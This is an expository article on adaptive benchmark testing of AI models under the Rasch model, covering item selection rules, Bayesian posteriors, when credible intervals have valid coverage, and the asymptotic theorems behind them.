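# Adaptive benchmark tests of AI models under the Rasch model: when are the credible intervals valid?

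## How does an adaptive test estimate an AI model's ability from a few benchmark items?

In computerized adaptive testing, a computer chooses each question based on the answers so far. A right answer leads to a harder question and a wrong answer to an easier one, until the score is precise enough or the test reaches a set length. Psychologists developed the method to test people. Weiss (2011), in *Better Data From Better Measurements Using Computerized Adaptive Testing*, traces it to Alfred Binet's 1905 intelligence test, in which an examiner moved a child up or down through groups of questions ordered by age. Large examinations such as the Graduate Record Examination were later run this way on computers. AI researchers now apply the method to benchmarks, the standard collections of questions and tasks used to compare AI models.

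An adaptive test gives an estimate of ability and a margin of error. A Bayesian test expresses the margin as a credible interval, a range that contains the ability with a stated probability, usually 95%, given the answers and the assumptions behind the calculation. Whether 95% of such intervals contain the true ability depends on how the test produces them.

### Short tests and item banks

Running a full benchmark has become expensive, especially for agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 task attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks, or a little under $2 per attempt. A single run of a leading model through the benchmark GAIA can cost $2,829.

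Developers pay such bills repeatedly because they test many versions of a model before releasing one. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, survey 119 papers on shortening benchmarks. They think researchers will often still need full runs for formal reporting, but can save by using shorter tests for model iteration, screening and repeated checks. Some of the methods they review fix a small subset of questions in advance, and for several popular benchmarks, under a fifth of the questions can give results close to those from the full set. Adaptive tests fit the subset to each model, choosing each question based on the last answer. This adds waiting time because the questions cannot all run at once. The percentage of right answers also no longer works as a score, because models get different questions, and 50% on hard questions indicates more ability than 50% on easy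 ones.

An item bank is a stock of questions or tasks, called items, whose properties evaluators have already estimated from the answers of earlier models, a step psychometricians call calibration. Each item is scored 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if it does not. With a calibrated bank and a formula that relates a model's ability and an item's properties to the model's answer, an evaluator can place two models on one scale even if they had no item in common.

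### The Rasch model

The simplest such formula in common use bears the name of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives each test-taker one number, the ability θ, and each item one number, the difficulty b, and sets the chance of a right answer at

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

Under the Rasch model, the chance p that a model answers an item correctly depends only on the difference between the model's ability θ and the item's difficulty b. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, 88% at two units and 95% at three. At one, two and three units below, it is 27%, 12% and 5%. The unit is called the logit because θ − b equals the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). The scale has no natural zero, so evaluators choose one, often the average ability of some reference group.

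The Rasch model assumes that all items have the same discrimination, meaning that the chance of success rises equally steeply with ability on each one. *Models*, a chapter of Stanford AIMS Lab's online textbook on measuring AI systems, describes a two-parameter model in which each item has its own discrimination, and a three-parameter model that adds a floor for lucky guesses, about 25% on a four-option question. Because the Rasch model leaves out these parameters, the number of right answers on a given set of items contains all the information about the AI model's ability, θ, and it makes no difference which items it got right.

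Suppose now that a model has answered n items of difficulties b₁ to bₙ, with results x₁ to xₙ, each 1 or 0. Write pⱼ for its chance on item j. The probability of exactly these results, read as a function of the unknown θ, is the likelihood:

L(θ) = the product over all items of pⱼ if xⱼ = 1, or 1 − pⱼ if xⱼ = 0.

Multiplying the probabilities of the individual answers is valid only under local independence, the assumption that one answer provides no information about another once the model's ability and the items' difficulties are known.

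A Bayesian evaluator also starts with a prior, a probability distribution for θ before the first answer. The usual choice is the standard normal distribution, N(0,1), with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Using Bayes' theorem, the evaluator multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product so that its total probability is one. The result is the posterior distribution. Its mean is the usual estimate of ability, and its standard deviation measures the remaining uncertainty. Cutting off 2.5% of the probability at each end leaves a 95% credible interval.

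The computer can update its estimate of the AI model's ability one answer at a time. *Bayes Nets in Educational Assessment* (Mislevy, Almond and colleagues, 2013) describes how the posterior after one item becomes the prior for the next, and how local independence allows the computer to discard each answer after using it in the update.

### Why the best item is one the model gets right half the time

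Some items reduce the uncertainty more than others. To see which, take the logarithm of the likelihood for one answer, which in the Rasch model is

x(θ − b) − log(1 + exp(θ − b)).

Its slope in θ is x − p. The slope of that slope is −p(1 − p). Statisticians measure the information in an answer by how sharply the log-likelihood curves, since a sharp peak singles out a narrow range of abilities and a flat one hardly narrows the range at all. The item information is therefore

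I(θ) = p(1 − p) = ¼ − (p − ½)².

The last form shows that information cannot exceed ¼ and reaches ¼ only where p = ½, that is, where the difficulty equals the ability. An item one logit away provides 0.197, two logits away 0.105, and three logits away 0.045, less than a fifth of the maximum. There is little to learn from a question whose outcome was almost certain beforehand. Van der Linden and Glas (2010), in *Elements of Adaptive Testing*, credit the general result to Birnbaum (1968). Where items differ in discrimination and nobody can guess, the best item also has the steepest curve.

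Information adds up over items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. A Rasch test of n perfectly matched items thus has a standard error of about 2/√n, which is 0.37 after 30 items and 0.2 after 100. No selection rule can make the standard error smaller than this.

### The loop

The true ability is unknown, so the test has to aim at its current estimate. That gives the procedure its circular form:

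1. Start from a prior for θ, such as N(0,1).
2. Choose an unused item from the bank, by a rule that favours informative items.
3. Give the item to the model and score the answer 1 or 0.
4. Update the posterior, and with it the estimate and the standard deviation.
5. Stop if the stopping rule allows it, and report the estimate and the interval. Otherwise return to step 2.

*Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of language models on medical questions that followed this pattern almost exactly. The test drew the first item at random. After each answer, it estimated ability as the posterior mean under an N(0,1) prior and picked the item with the most information at that value. Some runs stopped at a fixed length between 50 and 500 items, and others stopped once the standard error fell below a threshold. Balkır,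 Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) also describe the threshold rule for language models in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*. Under the Rasch model, a threshold of 0.25 requires at least 64 items, or 60 if the information in an N(0,1) prior counts as well.

The test keeps choosing items that the model has about an even chance of solving. As long as the bank has suitable items for each, a weak model and a strong one therefore both get about half their answers right, but the strong model's items are harder.

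### Rules for choosing the next item

The maximum-information rule selects the unused item with the largest p(1 − p) at the current ability estimate. In a Rasch bank, this is the item whose difficulty is closest to the estimate. *Item Selection Rules in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Barrada, Olea and colleagues, 2009) calls this rule the most commonly used. The rule ignores error in the estimate. *A Global Information Approach to Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Chang and Ying, 1996) warned that early in a test, when the estimate may be far off, the chosen items can be much less useful than they appear. The size of this loss depends on the response model. If items differ in discrimination, the rule may choose a very steep item whose difficulty is far from the true ability, where it gives almost no information. Rasch items have broad information curves, so an item whose difficulty is one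 logit from the true ability still gives 79% of the maximum information, and one two logits away gives 42%.

Bayesian rules take the uncertainty into account. The first came from Owen (1969), in *A Bayesian Approach to Tailored Testing*, a report that he developed into a journal article in 1975. Owen assumed a normal prior and items with known properties, and aimed to choose items that would keep the squared error of the estimate small, one step at a time. In practice the procedure selects an item whose difficulty is close to the posterior mean, and it ends when the posterior variance is small enough for the tester. The computers of the time could not work out the exact posterior while an examinee waited, so after every answer Owen replaced it with a normal distribution, using formulas that approximate the posterior mean and variance.

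By the 1990s that shortcut was no longer needed. Van der Linden (1998), in *Bayesian item-selection criteria for adaptive testing*, proposed a family of rules that use the true posterior. One of them, posterior-weighted information, averages p(1 − p) over the posterior distribution of ability and selects the item with the highest average. At the start of a test with an N(0,1) prior, the average is 0.207 for an item of difficulty 0 and 0.116 for an item of difficulty 2. The corresponding values under the maximum-information rule are 0.25 and 0.105, so averaging narrows the gap between the items but does not change which one is selected. Whenever the posterior is symmetric with a single peak, both rules prefer an item at its centre.

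Under the minimum expected posterior variance rule, the computer calculates the posterior variance after a right answer and after a wrong answer for each candidate item, and averages the two by how likely each answer is. It then picks the item with the lowest average. With the N(0,1) prior, whose variance is 1, an item of difficulty 0 reduces the expected variance to 0.83, and an item of difficulty 2 reduces it only to 0.90. Owen mentioned this rule as a more laborious alternative to his own. Yang, Wei and Chen (2024), in *On the Consistency of Bayesian Adaptive Testing under the Rasch Model*, later used decision theory to select the item that minimizes the expected loss of the ability estimate after the next answer. They present this as a new procedure, but it is the same rule if the loss is the squared error, because the expected loss is then the expected posterior variance.

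In a well-stocked Rasch bank, the choice of item-selection rule matters less than the literature might suggest. Rasch items differ only in difficulty, and all these rules select items whose difficulty is near the middle of the posterior for the model's ability.

### A run of five items

A small example illustrates the posterior. The figures come from numerical integration, not from a published result. The bank has several items at every half logit of difficulty, the prior is N(0,1), and the maximum-information rule selects each item using the current posterior mean. For comparison, the last column gives the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the ability that makes the observed answers most probable, ignoring the prior.

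| Item | Difficulty | Answer | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Maximum-likelihood estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | | | 0.00 | 1.00 | none |
| 1 | 0.0 | right | 0.41 | 0.91 | none |
| 2 | 0.5 | right | 0.78 | 0.84 | none |
| 3 | 1.0 | wrong | 0.50 | 0.78 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 0.5 | right | 0.77 | 0.73 | 1.63 |
| 5 | 1.0 | wrong | 0.55 | 0.69 | 1.02 |

The prior mean is 0, so the first item has difficulty 0. A right answer multiplies the normal curve by 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), which shrinks the curve at low abilities and barely changes it at high ones, so the mean rises to 0.41. The nearest items have difficulty 0.5, so the test gives one of those next. Another right answer raises the mean to 0.78, which is closer to 1.0 than to 0.5, so the third item has difficulty 1.0. The model gets it wrong, and the mean drops to 0.50.

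The estimate moves in smaller steps as the run goes on, because the posterior already reflects the earlier answers. The uncertainty falls slowly, though. After five answers, the 95% credible interval runs from −0.80 to 1.91, so the model's chance of answering an item of difficulty 0.5 correctly could be anywhere from 21% to 80%.

### When every answer is right

The empty cells in the last column of the table are no accident. Adding up the slopes x − p over all the items gives the slope of the whole log-likelihood:

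(number of right answers) − (expected number of right answers at θ).

The maximum-likelihood estimate is the ability at which the expected number of correct answers equals the number the AI model got right. If the model has got both of its first two items right, the expected number would have to be two, but it stays below two at every finite ability because the probability pⱼ of a correct answer never reaches 1. The likelihood therefore keeps rising as θ grows and has no maximum. If both answers are wrong, the likelihood keeps rising as θ falls, and again has no maximum.

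Such patterns turn up all the time at the start of an adaptive test. With well-matched items the first two answers agree in half of all runs and the first four in one run out of eight. A test that relies on maximum likelihood needs some makeshift for these cases. In a 40-item run that Weiss prints in full, the test-taker got the first item right, and the program then gave the hardest item in the bank to provoke a wrong answer. That answer was right too, and the program recorded an arbitrary ability of 4.00 after each of the two. The third item, the next hardest, brought the first wrong answer and with it a finite estimate of 2.52. By the eighth item the estimate had tumbled to 0.36 with a standard error of 1.00, and it finished at 1.55 with a standard error of 0.22. (A Rasch test could not have got below 0.32 in 40 items, so the items in that bank must have been steeper.)

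A prior keeps the ability estimate finite. The N(0,1) prior subtracts θ from the slope of the log-likelihood. After two right answers, the resulting slope is positive at low abilities and negative at high ones, and it crosses zero at 0.76, the peak of the posterior. The posterior mean is 0.78 here, and it is finite for every pattern of answers.

In the bottom row of the table, the answers alone give an ability estimate of 1.02, but the prior pulls it down to 0.55. This shift is sensible if the model comes from a population whose abilities cluster around zero, and misleading otherwise. Van der Linden and Glas caution that a prior centered in the wrong place can prolong the opening string of right or wrong answers. They expect the estimate to recover from a bad start in tests of more than 20 to 30 items.

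### What the interval takes for granted

The width of the interval reflects only the uncertainty from having few answers, and the calculation rests on four assumptions. The first is that the item difficulties are known, although they are estimates. Mislevy and colleagues describe treating them as known as normal practice in educational testing, where the estimates come from large samples of people. The second is that the Rasch curve is correct, with one slope for all items and no lucky guesses. The third is local independence, which can fail when several items share a reading passage or a prompt template, as Stanford AIMS Lab points out. The fourth is that the prior suits the model under test. A prior fitted to the abilities of earlier models may not, because the next model may be far stronger than any of them.

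## What must a credible interval do to count as valid?

Even if all four assumptions hold, the claim that a 95% interval contains the true ability 95% of the time is ambiguous, because the percentage depends on which runs of the test we count.

A 95% credible interval is Bayesian-valid if it contains the model's ability in at least 95% of runs when a new model is drawn from the prior for each run. It is frequentist-valid if the same holds at every fixed ability: among runs on models with ability θ = 2, for example, at least 95% of the intervals must contain 2. *Bernstein-von Mises for Adaptively Collected Data* (Du, Nair and Janson, 2025) uses both definitions for all kinds of adaptive data, including clinical trials, but requires the 95% only in the limit of infinite data.

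If the prior matches the true distribution of ability among models, Bayesian validity holds at any test length. The posterior is then the true distribution of ability among the models that would produce a given record of answers, so the interval contains the abilities of 95% of those models. Coverage is therefore also 95% on average over all records. This does not guarantee frequentist validity, because Bayesian coverage is the average of the coverage at each ability, weighted by the prior, so high coverage at common abilities can offset low coverage at rare ones.

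### An example with two abilities

In a hypothetical population, 90% of models are strong, with θ = 1, and 10% are weak, with θ = −1. All items have difficulty 0, so a strong model gets each one right 73% of the time and a weak model 27% of the time. Each right answer multiplies the odds that the model is strong by 2.72, and each wrong answer divides them by 2.72. With only two possible abilities, the credible interval becomes a credible set, the smallest set of abilities that holds at least 95% of the posterior probability. The figures below come from direct calculation, not from a published result.

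The test gives one item. The odds that the model is strong start at 9 to 1. A right answer raises them to about 24 to 1, or 96%, and the credible set then contains only the strong ability. A wrong answer lowers them to 3.3 to 1, or 77%, and the set contains both abilities. The set therefore always covers a strong model's ability. It misses a weak model's ability whenever that model gets the item right, which happens 27% of the time, so coverage for weak models is 73%. Coverage averaged over the population is 97%, so the set is Bayesian-valid, but it is not frequentist-valid because coverage for weak models is too low.

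The right standard depends on the decision. A developer screening hundreds of versions of a model can accept intervals with good coverage on average. An evaluator judging the most capable model so far cares only about that model, whose ability probably lies where the prior puts little probability.

### Why the selection rule drops out of the posterior

In an adaptive test the answers influence which items come next, so one might expect the posterior to need a correction. It needs none. Let s₁ be the probability that the selection rule picks the first item, s₂ the probability that it picks the second given the first item and its answer, and so on. At ability θ, the probability of the whole record, items and answers together, is

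(s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ) × L(θ),

where L(θ) is the same likelihood as for a fixed test. To get the posterior, the evaluator multiplies this by the prior and divides by the total over all abilities. The selection probabilities depend on earlier items and answers but not on θ, so they appear as the same factor above and below the line and cancel.

Suppose the bank in the five-item run described earlier has four items at each difficulty and the computer breaks ties at random. The selection probabilities are ¼, ¼, ¼, ⅓ and ⅓. Their product is 1/576 whether θ is −3 or 3, so it cancels from the posterior. The probability of stopping also cancels if the stopping rule depends only on the record. Du and colleagues rely on this cancellation in their proofs.

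Strong models get harder items, but ability affects the choice of items only through the models' answers, which the likelihood already includes.

Mislevy and Chang (1998) address a related puzzle in *Does Adaptive Testing Violate Local Independence?*, published in *Psychometrika* in 2000. The usual definition of local independence was written for fixed tests, and it appears to give the wrong probabilities for patterns of answers in an adaptive test. A three-item test from van Rijn, Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusted Residuals for Evaluating Conditional Independence in IRT Models*, illustrates the problem. Everyone answers item A, and then the easier item B after a wrong answer or the harder item C after a right one. Every run that includes B therefore has a wrong answer to A, even for models with an even chance of getting A right.

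Mislevy and Chang resolve the paradox by adding notation for item selection. Suppose the model has ability 0 and items A, B and C have difficulties 0, −1 and 1. The record "A wrong, then B right" has the probability given by the product formula, 0.5 × 0.73 = 0.37, and the probabilities of the four possible records add up to 1. The formula fails only if one treats A and B as fixed in advance and asks for the distribution of answers to them. Adaptive selection therefore does not break local independence, although items can depend on each other for other reasons.

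### When the choice of items is itself evidence

The cancellation fails if the selection rule uses information about ability that the likelihood leaves out. In *A General Framework for Modeling Missing Data Due to Item Selection*, Jewsbury, Lu and van Rijn call selection internal when it depends on earlier performance in the test, and external when it depends on information collected separately, such as a student's level of education.

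An AI evaluator might do the same with a model's size. Suppose large models start on a hard item and small ones on an easy item, and that 80% of strong models are large but only 10% of weak ones are. Learning that a model started on a hard item then multiplies the odds that it is strong by eight, before it has answered anything. A posterior that starts from the common prior ignores this evidence. The evaluator can fix this by using a separate prior for each size, so that the selection probabilities cancel again. Coverage at a fixed ability is less sensitive to this mistake. If the evaluator chooses the items before the first answer, the answers have the same distribution as in any fixed test.

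Less obviously, selection can also depend on information missing from the likelihood when an evaluation system reports the probability that a model assigns to each answer option. This happens if the rule uses those probabilities to pick the next item but the likelihood includes only whether each answer was right or wrong.

Missing answers raise the same issue. Mislevy and Wu (1996), in *Missing Responses and IRT Ability Estimation*, examine whether an evaluator can ignore answers that are unseen because of adaptive testing, time limits, omissions or a test-taker's own choice of tasks. AI agents also leave answers missing when they run out of tokens or time. If an evaluator drops those tasks from the record, and the agent would have failed most of them, the ability estimate will be too high.

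### Why correct posteriors can have poor coverage

The posterior is conditioned on the one record the evaluator has, while coverage at a fixed ability θ takes into account every record that could have occurred. Coverage is the sum of the probabilities, at θ, of all records whose intervals contain θ. Each probability includes that record's selection factors, which differ from record to record and do not cancel from the sum.

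Van Rijn and colleagues describe this using terms that the statistician Donald Rubin introduced in 1976. Data are missing at random if, given the answers the evaluator has seen, the chance that an item goes unasked does not depend on the unseen answers. They are missing completely at random if that chance does not depend on the seen answers either. Mislevy and Wu proved that data from adaptive tests are missing at random, but not completely at random. This is enough for likelihood-based inference, including Bayesian inference, but not for inference that compares a statistic with its distribution over repeated tests.

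The two-ability population shows how large the effect can be. A test that continues until the credible set contains a single ability stops when right answers outnumber wrong ones by one, or wrong answers outnumber right ones by six.

| Test | Coverage for strong models | Coverage for weak models | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One item | 100% | 73% | 97% |
| Seven items | almost 100% | 91% | 99% |
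| Until one ability remains | 99.8% | 63% | 96% |

Under this stopping rule, a weak model answers 7.4 items on average, but coverage is worse than after a single item. The test ends with the wrong conclusion the first time the weak model is ahead. Each posterior is still correct, in that 96% of the models whose tests end with "strong" are strong.

Most adaptive ability tests stop at a fixed length or a set standard error, which harms the validity of intervals much less than stopping at a desired conclusion. Longer tests also weaken the prior's influence. But Du and colleagues show that, for some adaptive designs, coverage can stay wrong even when the prior no longer matters, unless the design is also stable, meaning that the accumulated information settles to a predictable amount.

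### What is repeated when the test-taker is a language model?

A weak model in the example gets an item right 27% of the time, but it is not obvious what the 27% is a percentage of. Psychometricians have the same difficulty when they test people. Holland (1990) distinguished a "stochastic subject" interpretation of these probabilities from a random-sampling one.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, explain two interpretations of a response probability with an imaginary test-taker, John, who has a 70% chance of solving 2 + 2. If John is a stochastic subject, he would get it right in 70% of independent attempts. On the sampling interpretation, 70% of people at John's level always get it right and the other 30% always get it wrong, so the only randomness is in who is picked from that group. Rasch's *An Individualistic Approach to Item Analysis*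 is closer to the stochastic subject, since it assigns a probability to each person's attempt at an item. No experiment on people can decide between the two interpretations, because the experimenter would have to erase John's memory between attempts.

This experiment is easy to run on a language model. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that a model can answer the same item many times independently if it keeps no memory between queries and its temperature, the setting that controls randomness in its output, is above zero. The share of correct answers then estimates that model's own probability of answering the item correctly. With 100 samples, the standard error is at most five percentage points.

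So an evaluator who talks about repeating a test could mean at least three things.

**When fresh samples are drawn from the same model on the same items**, chance comes from the model's decoding. Khalaf, Vithana and colleagues (2026), in *Circuits of LLM Classifiers*, note that repeated runs of one prompt can return conflicting labels unless the temperature is zero, a setting they say is rare in practice. Fully deterministic decoding removes this source of chance. If the selection rule is also deterministic, every run produces the same items, answers and interval, so coverage for that model is either 0% or 100%. Temperature zero does not guarantee deterministic decoding. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, cite earlier work in which the probabilities reported by GPT-4 Turbo varied between identical queries even at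 temperature zero with a fixed seed.

**Fresh items of the same difficulty.** A deterministic model can have a 50% chance of success at a given difficulty, in the sense that it solves half the items there. The chance comes from the draw of items, so the evaluator has to treat the bank as a sample from a larger supply. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, a paper on what AI evaluations measure, split that draw into choosing a question and choosing its wording. Benchmarks usually give each question only one wording, so even a fresh set of questions doesn't test the choice of wording.

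Holland's sampling interpretation requires **new models of the same ability**. Bayesian validity also requires new models, but drawn from the prior. More samples from one model cannot replace them. As Takayama and Shimizu note, repeated queries may reduce noise but do not add independent respondents.

An interval about ability should usually be judged by repeating the test with fresh items. Resampling answers to the same items can make the estimate look more precise than it is. Suppose the items are matched to a model's ability, and the model solves half of them in 90% of samples and the other half in 10%. Its average chance of success is 50%, so the variance of an answer is 0.25, as the Rasch model implies. Resampling the same item accounts for 0.09 of this variance, and differences between items account for 0.16. After 100 such items the Rasch standard error is 0.20, but estimates from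 reruns of the same 100 items would have a standard deviation of only 0.12, and with deterministic decoding they would not vary at all. Close agreement between reruns is therefore no evidence that the interval is wide enough.

It is also a mistake to count ten answers to the same item as answers to ten different items. The Rasch likelihood represents an item only by its difficulty, so ten copies of a deterministic answer would count as ten separate pieces of evidence. Khalaf and colleagues treat repeated answers as independent within a given prompt, while noting that errors can be correlated across prompts.

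### Latent ability, full-bank score and capability in use

Coverage also depends on what the interval is supposed to contain. Jo and Wilson argue that a benchmark score is evidence of capability only under some theory of what capability is, and that evaluators should state theirs. They give the contrasting example of a detector for a rare disease, whose purpose determines which errors matter and therefore which metric to use. A broad benchmark such as MMLU-Pro, whose questions can require recall, language and several kinds of reasoning at once, has no equally clear purpose. Most evaluations report average accuracy, which in effect treats every question as equally informative. Adaptive tests instead assume that a latent ability generates the answers. Jo and Wilson do not think one theory is always better, but they show that the choice of theory can change the conclusions.

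The case for latent ability is strongest when models answer different items. Accuracy cannot rank them in that case, but under the Rasch model the ratio of two models' odds of success is the same on every item. Accuracy also compresses differences in ability at the ends of the scale. On items of difficulty 0, moving from θ = 0 to θ = 1 adds 23 percentage points to expected accuracy, while moving from 3 to 4 adds only 3. Stanford AIMS Lab goes further and argues that reporting an average is justified only if the Rasch model holds, because only then does the number of right answers contain all the information about ability. That is a good argument against reading the average as a measure of ability, but it doesn't apply if the goal is to know how many items in the bank the model can solve.

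This number, the full-bank score, needs a different interval. Suppose a bank has 400 items that all match the model's ability, and the test gives 100 of them. The standard error of θ is 0.20, which converts to 5.0 percentage points of expected score. The standard error for the actual full-bank score is 4.3 points, because the evaluator has already seen a quarter of the answers. If the test continues through all 400 items, the full-bank score becomes known exactly, while θ still has a standard error of 0.10. Unlike θ, the full-bank score can be observed, so an evaluator can check its interval by running the whole bank.

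Neither quantity is the same as capability in use, which is what the model can do in the work people want it for. Takayama and Shimizu define ability as performance within a particular benchmark domain and evaluation protocol, and warn against reading it as general intelligence. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a coding benchmark scraped from public sources, which may measure memorization even if its scale is perfectly regular.

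Jo and Wilson add that a model's errors are often systematic. Wording, sampling settings and the system prompt can all shift performance, and standard response models treat such shifts as random noise. Adding items does not average out a shift that affects all of them. If a poor system prompt lowers a model's performance by half a logit on every item, a 95% interval from 30 well-matched items contains the ability the model would show under a good prompt about 72% of the time. With 100 items the interval is narrower, and the figure drops to 29%. Both figures use a normal approximation that ignores the prior.

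## What has been proved about Bayesian adaptive testing under the Rasch model?

Most theorems about adaptive tests describe what happens as the number of items grows without limit. The most basic property they establish is consistency, which means that the probability of the ability estimate missing the true ability by more than any fixed margin falls to zero as the test gets longer. Consistency does not guarantee that a credible interval has the right coverage, because coverage depends on how the error of the interval's centre compares with the interval's width, and both shrink as items are added.

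In many statistical problems, the conditions of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem hold, and the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, with a variance of one divided by the total information. *Bayesian nonparametric statistics, St-Flour lecture notes* (2024) calls this a limiting shape result and compares it to the central limit theorem. *A deterministic and computable Bernstein-von Mises theorem* (2019) traces the idea to Laplace, and the first explicit versions to Bernstein in 1911 and von Mises in 1931. It also states that if the model is correct, credible intervals are, in the limit, valid frequentist confidence intervals.

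The normal shape comes from the log-likelihood, which looks like a parabola near its peak:

log L(θ) ≈ log L(θ̂) − ½ I(θ̂)(θ − θ̂)².

θ̂ is the maximum-likelihood estimate and I is the total information. The exponential of a downward parabola is a normal curve, here with variance 1/I. The prior hardly varies over such a narrow range of abilities, so multiplying by it barely changes the curve. With a hundred times as many items, the posterior is ten times narrower, but the shift caused by the prior is about a hundred times smaller.

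The textbook version of the theorem assumes independent answers that all follow one distribution. In an adaptive test the second item depends on the first answer, so neither assumption holds.

### Items fixed in advance

Psychometricians long took it for granted that the posterior of ability is roughly normal after a long test. Chang and Stout (1993) called this "folklore" and gave a proof in *The Asymptotic Posterior Normality of the Latent Trait in an IRT Model*. (IRT is item response theory, the family of models that includes the Rasch model.) Kornely and Kateri (2022) report in *Asymptotic Posterior Normality of Multivariate Latent Traits in an IRT Model* that Holland had needed the property for a conjecture a few years before that proof and knew of no thorough discussion of it.

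Kornely and Kateri restate the five conditions of the 1993 proof, which concern the prior, the smoothness of the response curves, how well the items separate one ability from another, and the average information per item. Under the Rasch model, all five hold if the difficulties stay within a bounded range and the prior density is continuous and positive at the true ability, as it is for a standard normal prior.

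The bound on difficulty matters because infinitely many items can provide little information. Suppose a model of ability 0 answers items of difficulty 1, 2, 3 and so on forever. Each item gives much less information than the one before, and the total is only 0.375, as much as one and a half well-matched items would give. The posterior would therefore never concentrate on a single ability.

Chang and Stout proved three versions of the result. In the first, the test-taker has a fixed ability, and the posterior probability of any range measured in standard errors from θ̂ converges in probability to its value under a normal distribution. The second strengthens this to convergence with probability one. The third applies to a test-taker drawn at random from a population whose abilities lie in a finite interval.

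For items fixed in advance, correct coverage then follows easily. The answers are independent, so by the ordinary central limit theorem the error in θ̂ is approximately normal with variance 1/I. The posterior is centred on θ̂ and has the same variance, so a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of θ̂. It contains the true θ whenever θ̂ is within 1.96 standard errors of it, which happens 95% of the time.

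Kornely and Kateri later proved the posterior result for tests that measure several abilities at once. In *A Note on the Asymptotic Posterior Normality of Multivariate Latent Traits* (2025), they proved it for items with more than two possible scores. None of these proofs covers tests in which the choice of items depends on the answers.

### Maximum likelihood with adaptive items

Chang and Ying (2009), in *Nonlinear Sequential Designs for Logistic Item Response Theory Models*, studied the maximum-information rule. Their test begins with harder and harder items after right answers, or easier and easier ones after wrong answers, until there is at least one right and one wrong answer. From then on, the maximum-likelihood estimate of ability exists, and each new item has a difficulty equal to the current estimate. This requires an ideal bank with an item at every difficulty.

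Chang and Ying proved that, under the Rasch model, the estimate converges to the true ability with probability one and √(n/4)(θ̂ − θ) approaches a standard normal distribution. The limiting variance of 4/n is the same as if the evaluator had known the ability from the start and given n perfectly matched items. The interval θ̂ ± 3.92/√n therefore has 95% coverage in the limit at every fixed ability. For more realistic item banks, which contain only certain difficulties, they state that consistency and normality still hold, with the inverse of the information as the variance, but they give no separate proof.

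Their proof replaces independence with a weaker property. Let

S = the sum over all items of (xⱼ − pⱼ),

where pⱼ is the chance of a right answer at the true ability. This is the slope of the log-likelihood at the true ability, which statisticians call the score. Once the rule has picked the next item, the expected value of xⱼ is pⱼ, so the expected change in S is zero, no matter how the rule used the earlier answers. A running total with this property is called a martingale. The standard example is a gambler's winnings in a fair game. The gambler can choose each bet in the light of past results, but this doesn't make the game favourable. Laws of large numbers and central limit theorems exist for martingales as well as for independent sums.

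For the two-parameter model, where items differ in discrimination, Chang and Ying state an additional condition that the central limit theorem needs. The sum of the squared discriminations, divided by some sequence fixed in advance, must converge to one. The Rasch model meets this condition because every discrimination is 1, so the sum after n items is n.

Without limits on discrimination, even consistency can fail. Chang and Ying construct a test in which the kth item has discrimination k³. The estimate moves in smaller steps as the items get steeper. With positive probability, the test taker gets a long run of early items wrong and every later item right, yet the estimate stays more than one logit below the true ability forever. If discrimination falls as 1/k, the total information stays finite and the estimate never settles on the true ability. Neither problem can occur in a Rasch test,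 because all its items have the same discrimination.

The theorem also depends on one selection rule. Wang, Fellouris and Chang proved consistency without that restriction in *Sequential Design for Computerized Adaptive Testing that Allows for Response Revision* (2015). They modeled multiple-choice items, and the Rasch model is a special case with two answer categories. If the item parameters stay within a bounded set, the maximum-likelihood estimate converges to the true ability with probability one under any selection rule. Their proof of asymptotic normality still requires the maximum-information rule, because it needs the average information per item to converge. A version of the paper appeared in *Statistica Sinica* as *Computerized Adaptive Testing that Allows for Response Revision* (2017).

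### Assumptions for the Bayesian result

All of these adaptive results concern the maximum-likelihood estimate, but a Bayesian test reports a posterior. Yang and colleagues address the Bayesian case. According to them, Owen had proved consistency only for his own procedure, and van der Linden had merely called the convergence of Bayesian estimates well known. They do not cite Wang and colleagues. Their paper dates from 10 December 2024 and does not appear to have been revised or published in a journal since.

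The proofs require abilities to lie in a bounded set and the prior to have a density that is positive and bounded above on that set. This excludes the standard normal prior, which extends over the whole line, but cutting it off at −5 and 5 satisfies the assumption and removes less than a millionth of its probability. The true ability must also lie inside the range. If the prior covers only −3 to 3 and the model's ability is 4, the posterior will concentrate near 3 however long the test runs. Within the range, the shape of the prior makes no difference in the limit of a long test, so Yang and colleagues describe their estimators as robust to a wrong prior.

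The difficulties must also come from a bounded set, which is true of any finite bank. The response model also assumes known difficulties, a correct Rasch curve and local independence. But the theorems let the number of items go to infinity, so a test with a finite bank would eventually have to reuse items. An AI model that always gives the same answer to the same item would then violate local independence. The limit therefore makes sense only if the evaluator can keep adding new items.

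### Concentration and consistency

Theorem 4.1 of Yang and colleagues concerns how fast the posterior concentrates around the true ability θ₀ when the sequence of item difficulties is fixed and bounded. The intended result is that after J items, nearly all the posterior probability lies within M/√J of θ₀, where M may grow with J as slowly as one likes. Loosely, the posterior narrows at the rate 1/√J, so four times as many items make it half as wide.

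The printed theorem has a different distance, √J × M, which must be a mistake. When J is large, no two abilities in a bounded set can be that far apart, so the printed statement is trivially true. The appendix checks the conditions of a general theorem by Ghosal and van der Vaart (2007) that gives the rate 1/√J, so this is clearly the intended rate.

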